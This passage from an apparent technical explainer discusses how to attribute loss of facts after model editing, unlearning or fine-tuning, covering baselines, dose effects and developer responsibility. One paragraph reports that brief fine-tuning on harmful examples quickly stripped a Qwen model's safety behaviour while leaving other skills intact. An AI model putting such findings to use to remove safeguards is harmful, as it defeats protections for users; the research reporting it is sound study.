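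Adding coupling to general damage is harder to defend, because an answer flips only once its margin runs out. Suppose an answer has a margin of 3, and general damage and coupling each lower it by 2. The answer flips, but removing either one would have prevented this, so each seems responsible for the whole loss. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, would assign half to each. That split is a convention about fairness and doesn't describe anything in the model.

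Something like this happened to the model trained on two lists of answers. When its accuracy was at its lowest, 53%, the researchers separated the change shared by all the affected facts from the changes specific to each fact. Subtracting the shared change restored accuracy to 99%, so the specific changes did almost no harm by themselves. The shared change alone also did less harm than the two together. It had brought the model's answers close to flipping from right to wrong, and the specific changes then flipped many of them.

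A developer can avoid part of this problem by measuring the shift in each fact's margin instead of counting flips. But margin shifts can also fail to add up, because the layers of a network work together. MEMIT changes five layers, and Anand tried applying each layer's change separately. The five separate changes reduced the spread of the model's preferences by about 0.03 in total, while the full edit reduced it by 0.38. Halving an edit may therefore remove much more or much less than half of the harm.

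Coupling probably also depends on dose. A small step of gradient ascent affects a related fact in proportion to the step size, so an estimate of 1.2 for the book at dose 2 shouldn't be used for dose 1.

### Popular facts and the choice of comparison

Wang and Bagci found that common answers survive random damage well, but Zhang and colleagues found that false updates flip facts with common answers more often. A developer who measured fragility with random noise would therefore underestimate the risk to these facts and wrongly attribute the extra flips to coupling with one particular target.

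Suppose the fact that a city is in the United States has a fragility of 0.1 under random noise, but false updates about unrelated subjects damage it as if its fragility were 0.4. After a new update at dose 2, the observed damage is 0.8. Noise at that dose would cause damage of only 0.2, so the other 0.6 seems to come from the new target. But if the baseline is the unrelated updates instead, none of the damage comes from the new target, because teaching the model almost any false fact at that dose would have caused the same 0.8.

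The developer therefore needs to estimate fragility separately for each kind of intervention. Comparing an update with random noise shows how much its direction adds to general damage, and comparing it with the same method applied to other targets shows how much this particular target adds. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers running unlearning experiments match each control to the role they are testing and report the size of the changes they actually made.

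Comparing a change to random noise of the same size is especially misleading for large models. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved several models' weights in random directions and found that test scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance, then collapsed. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a safety test, they estimate with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random changes of a given small size are harmless. But a change of the same size in the most harmful direction they found destroyed every ability they tested.

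Fine-tuning fell between these extremes, and its effect depended on the training data. Chen and colleagues trained the Qwen model on harmful examples for only ten steps. Moving the weights in the resulting direction quickly destroyed the model's safety behaviour but left its scores in mathematics, code and general knowledge mostly intact. Random noise of equal size would have harmed nothing, so a developer who used noise as the comparison would attribute every loss to the target, including the loss of facts that almost any other update would have broken.

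Noise that does as much overall damage as the update avoids that mistake, but it has to be much larger than the update. It may then push the model past the point where all its abilities start to fail together, which the real update never did. For a directed update, the same method applied to other targets is usually a better comparison, and noise is most useful as a comparison for compression.

The timing of the test also affects the result. In the experiment with two lists of answers, a researcher who tested after 30 steps would have blamed the choice of new facts for a collapse, but one who tested during the recovery would have found little to explain.

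### Cause and responsibility

A developer can be responsible for losing a fact even if the fact was fragile. In the worked example, the model's knowledge of the capital of Palau has a 37% chance of surviving dose 2, but would have a 61% chance at dose 1. If dose 1 would have been enough to remove what the model knows about author X's private life, whoever chose dose 2 is responsible for the extra losses. A developer who knew about the fragility in advance is more responsible, because they could have foreseen the loss.

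Responsibility also depends on whether the developer could have avoided the side effect. Kalajdzievski found that the better a model learned a new task through LoRA, the more it forgot, and that neither stopping training early nor training fewer weights avoided this. A developer in 2024 could therefore reasonably have thought that some forgetting was unavoidable when a model learned a new task.

That defence is weaker now because the penalty that Kaplan and colleagues placed on changes in the model's output prevented most of the forgetting and barely slowed new learning. Final accuracy on the old facts was 91%, compared with 78% to 84% for LoRA and several methods that restrict the weights directly. When the training data was general instructions, the penalty slightly improved the model's responses. An automatic judge preferred them to a reference 52.3% of the time, up from 50.5%. So even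 where overlap between new and old facts causes forgetting, the developer could have avoided most of it by choosing another training method. The penalty does require running a frozen copy of the model during training, which takes extra compute.

The person who chooses the target may help cause damage without being at fault. Someone who asks a company to remove their private details has a good reason to ask and no control over how the company does it. The company chooses the texts for the forget set, and it can choose them well or badly. When *Confess What You Know* replaced a benchmark's forget sets with ones chosen to match what the model knew, three unlearning methods removed more of the targeted knowledge, and performance on neighbouring facts stayed about the same.

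Some damage may also be a proper consequence of the request, which is why Dolgova and Stich use a retrained model as their baseline. Suppose a model retrained without the forget set had 0.5 more damage on author X's book than the 0.6 expected from fragility, because the original model had learned much of what it knew about the book from the deleted texts. Of the 1.2 due to the target, 0.5 would then come from the request itself and 0.7 from how the company carried it out. Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, so this division is easier to measure in small models.

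The company that trained the model shares responsibility for entanglement it could have prevented. The training that separated biology from other subjects had to begin before anyone tried to remove biology, so a company can realistically take this precaution for hazardous subjects it expects to remove. The company could hardly have prepared the model for a request to remove knowledge of one particular author.
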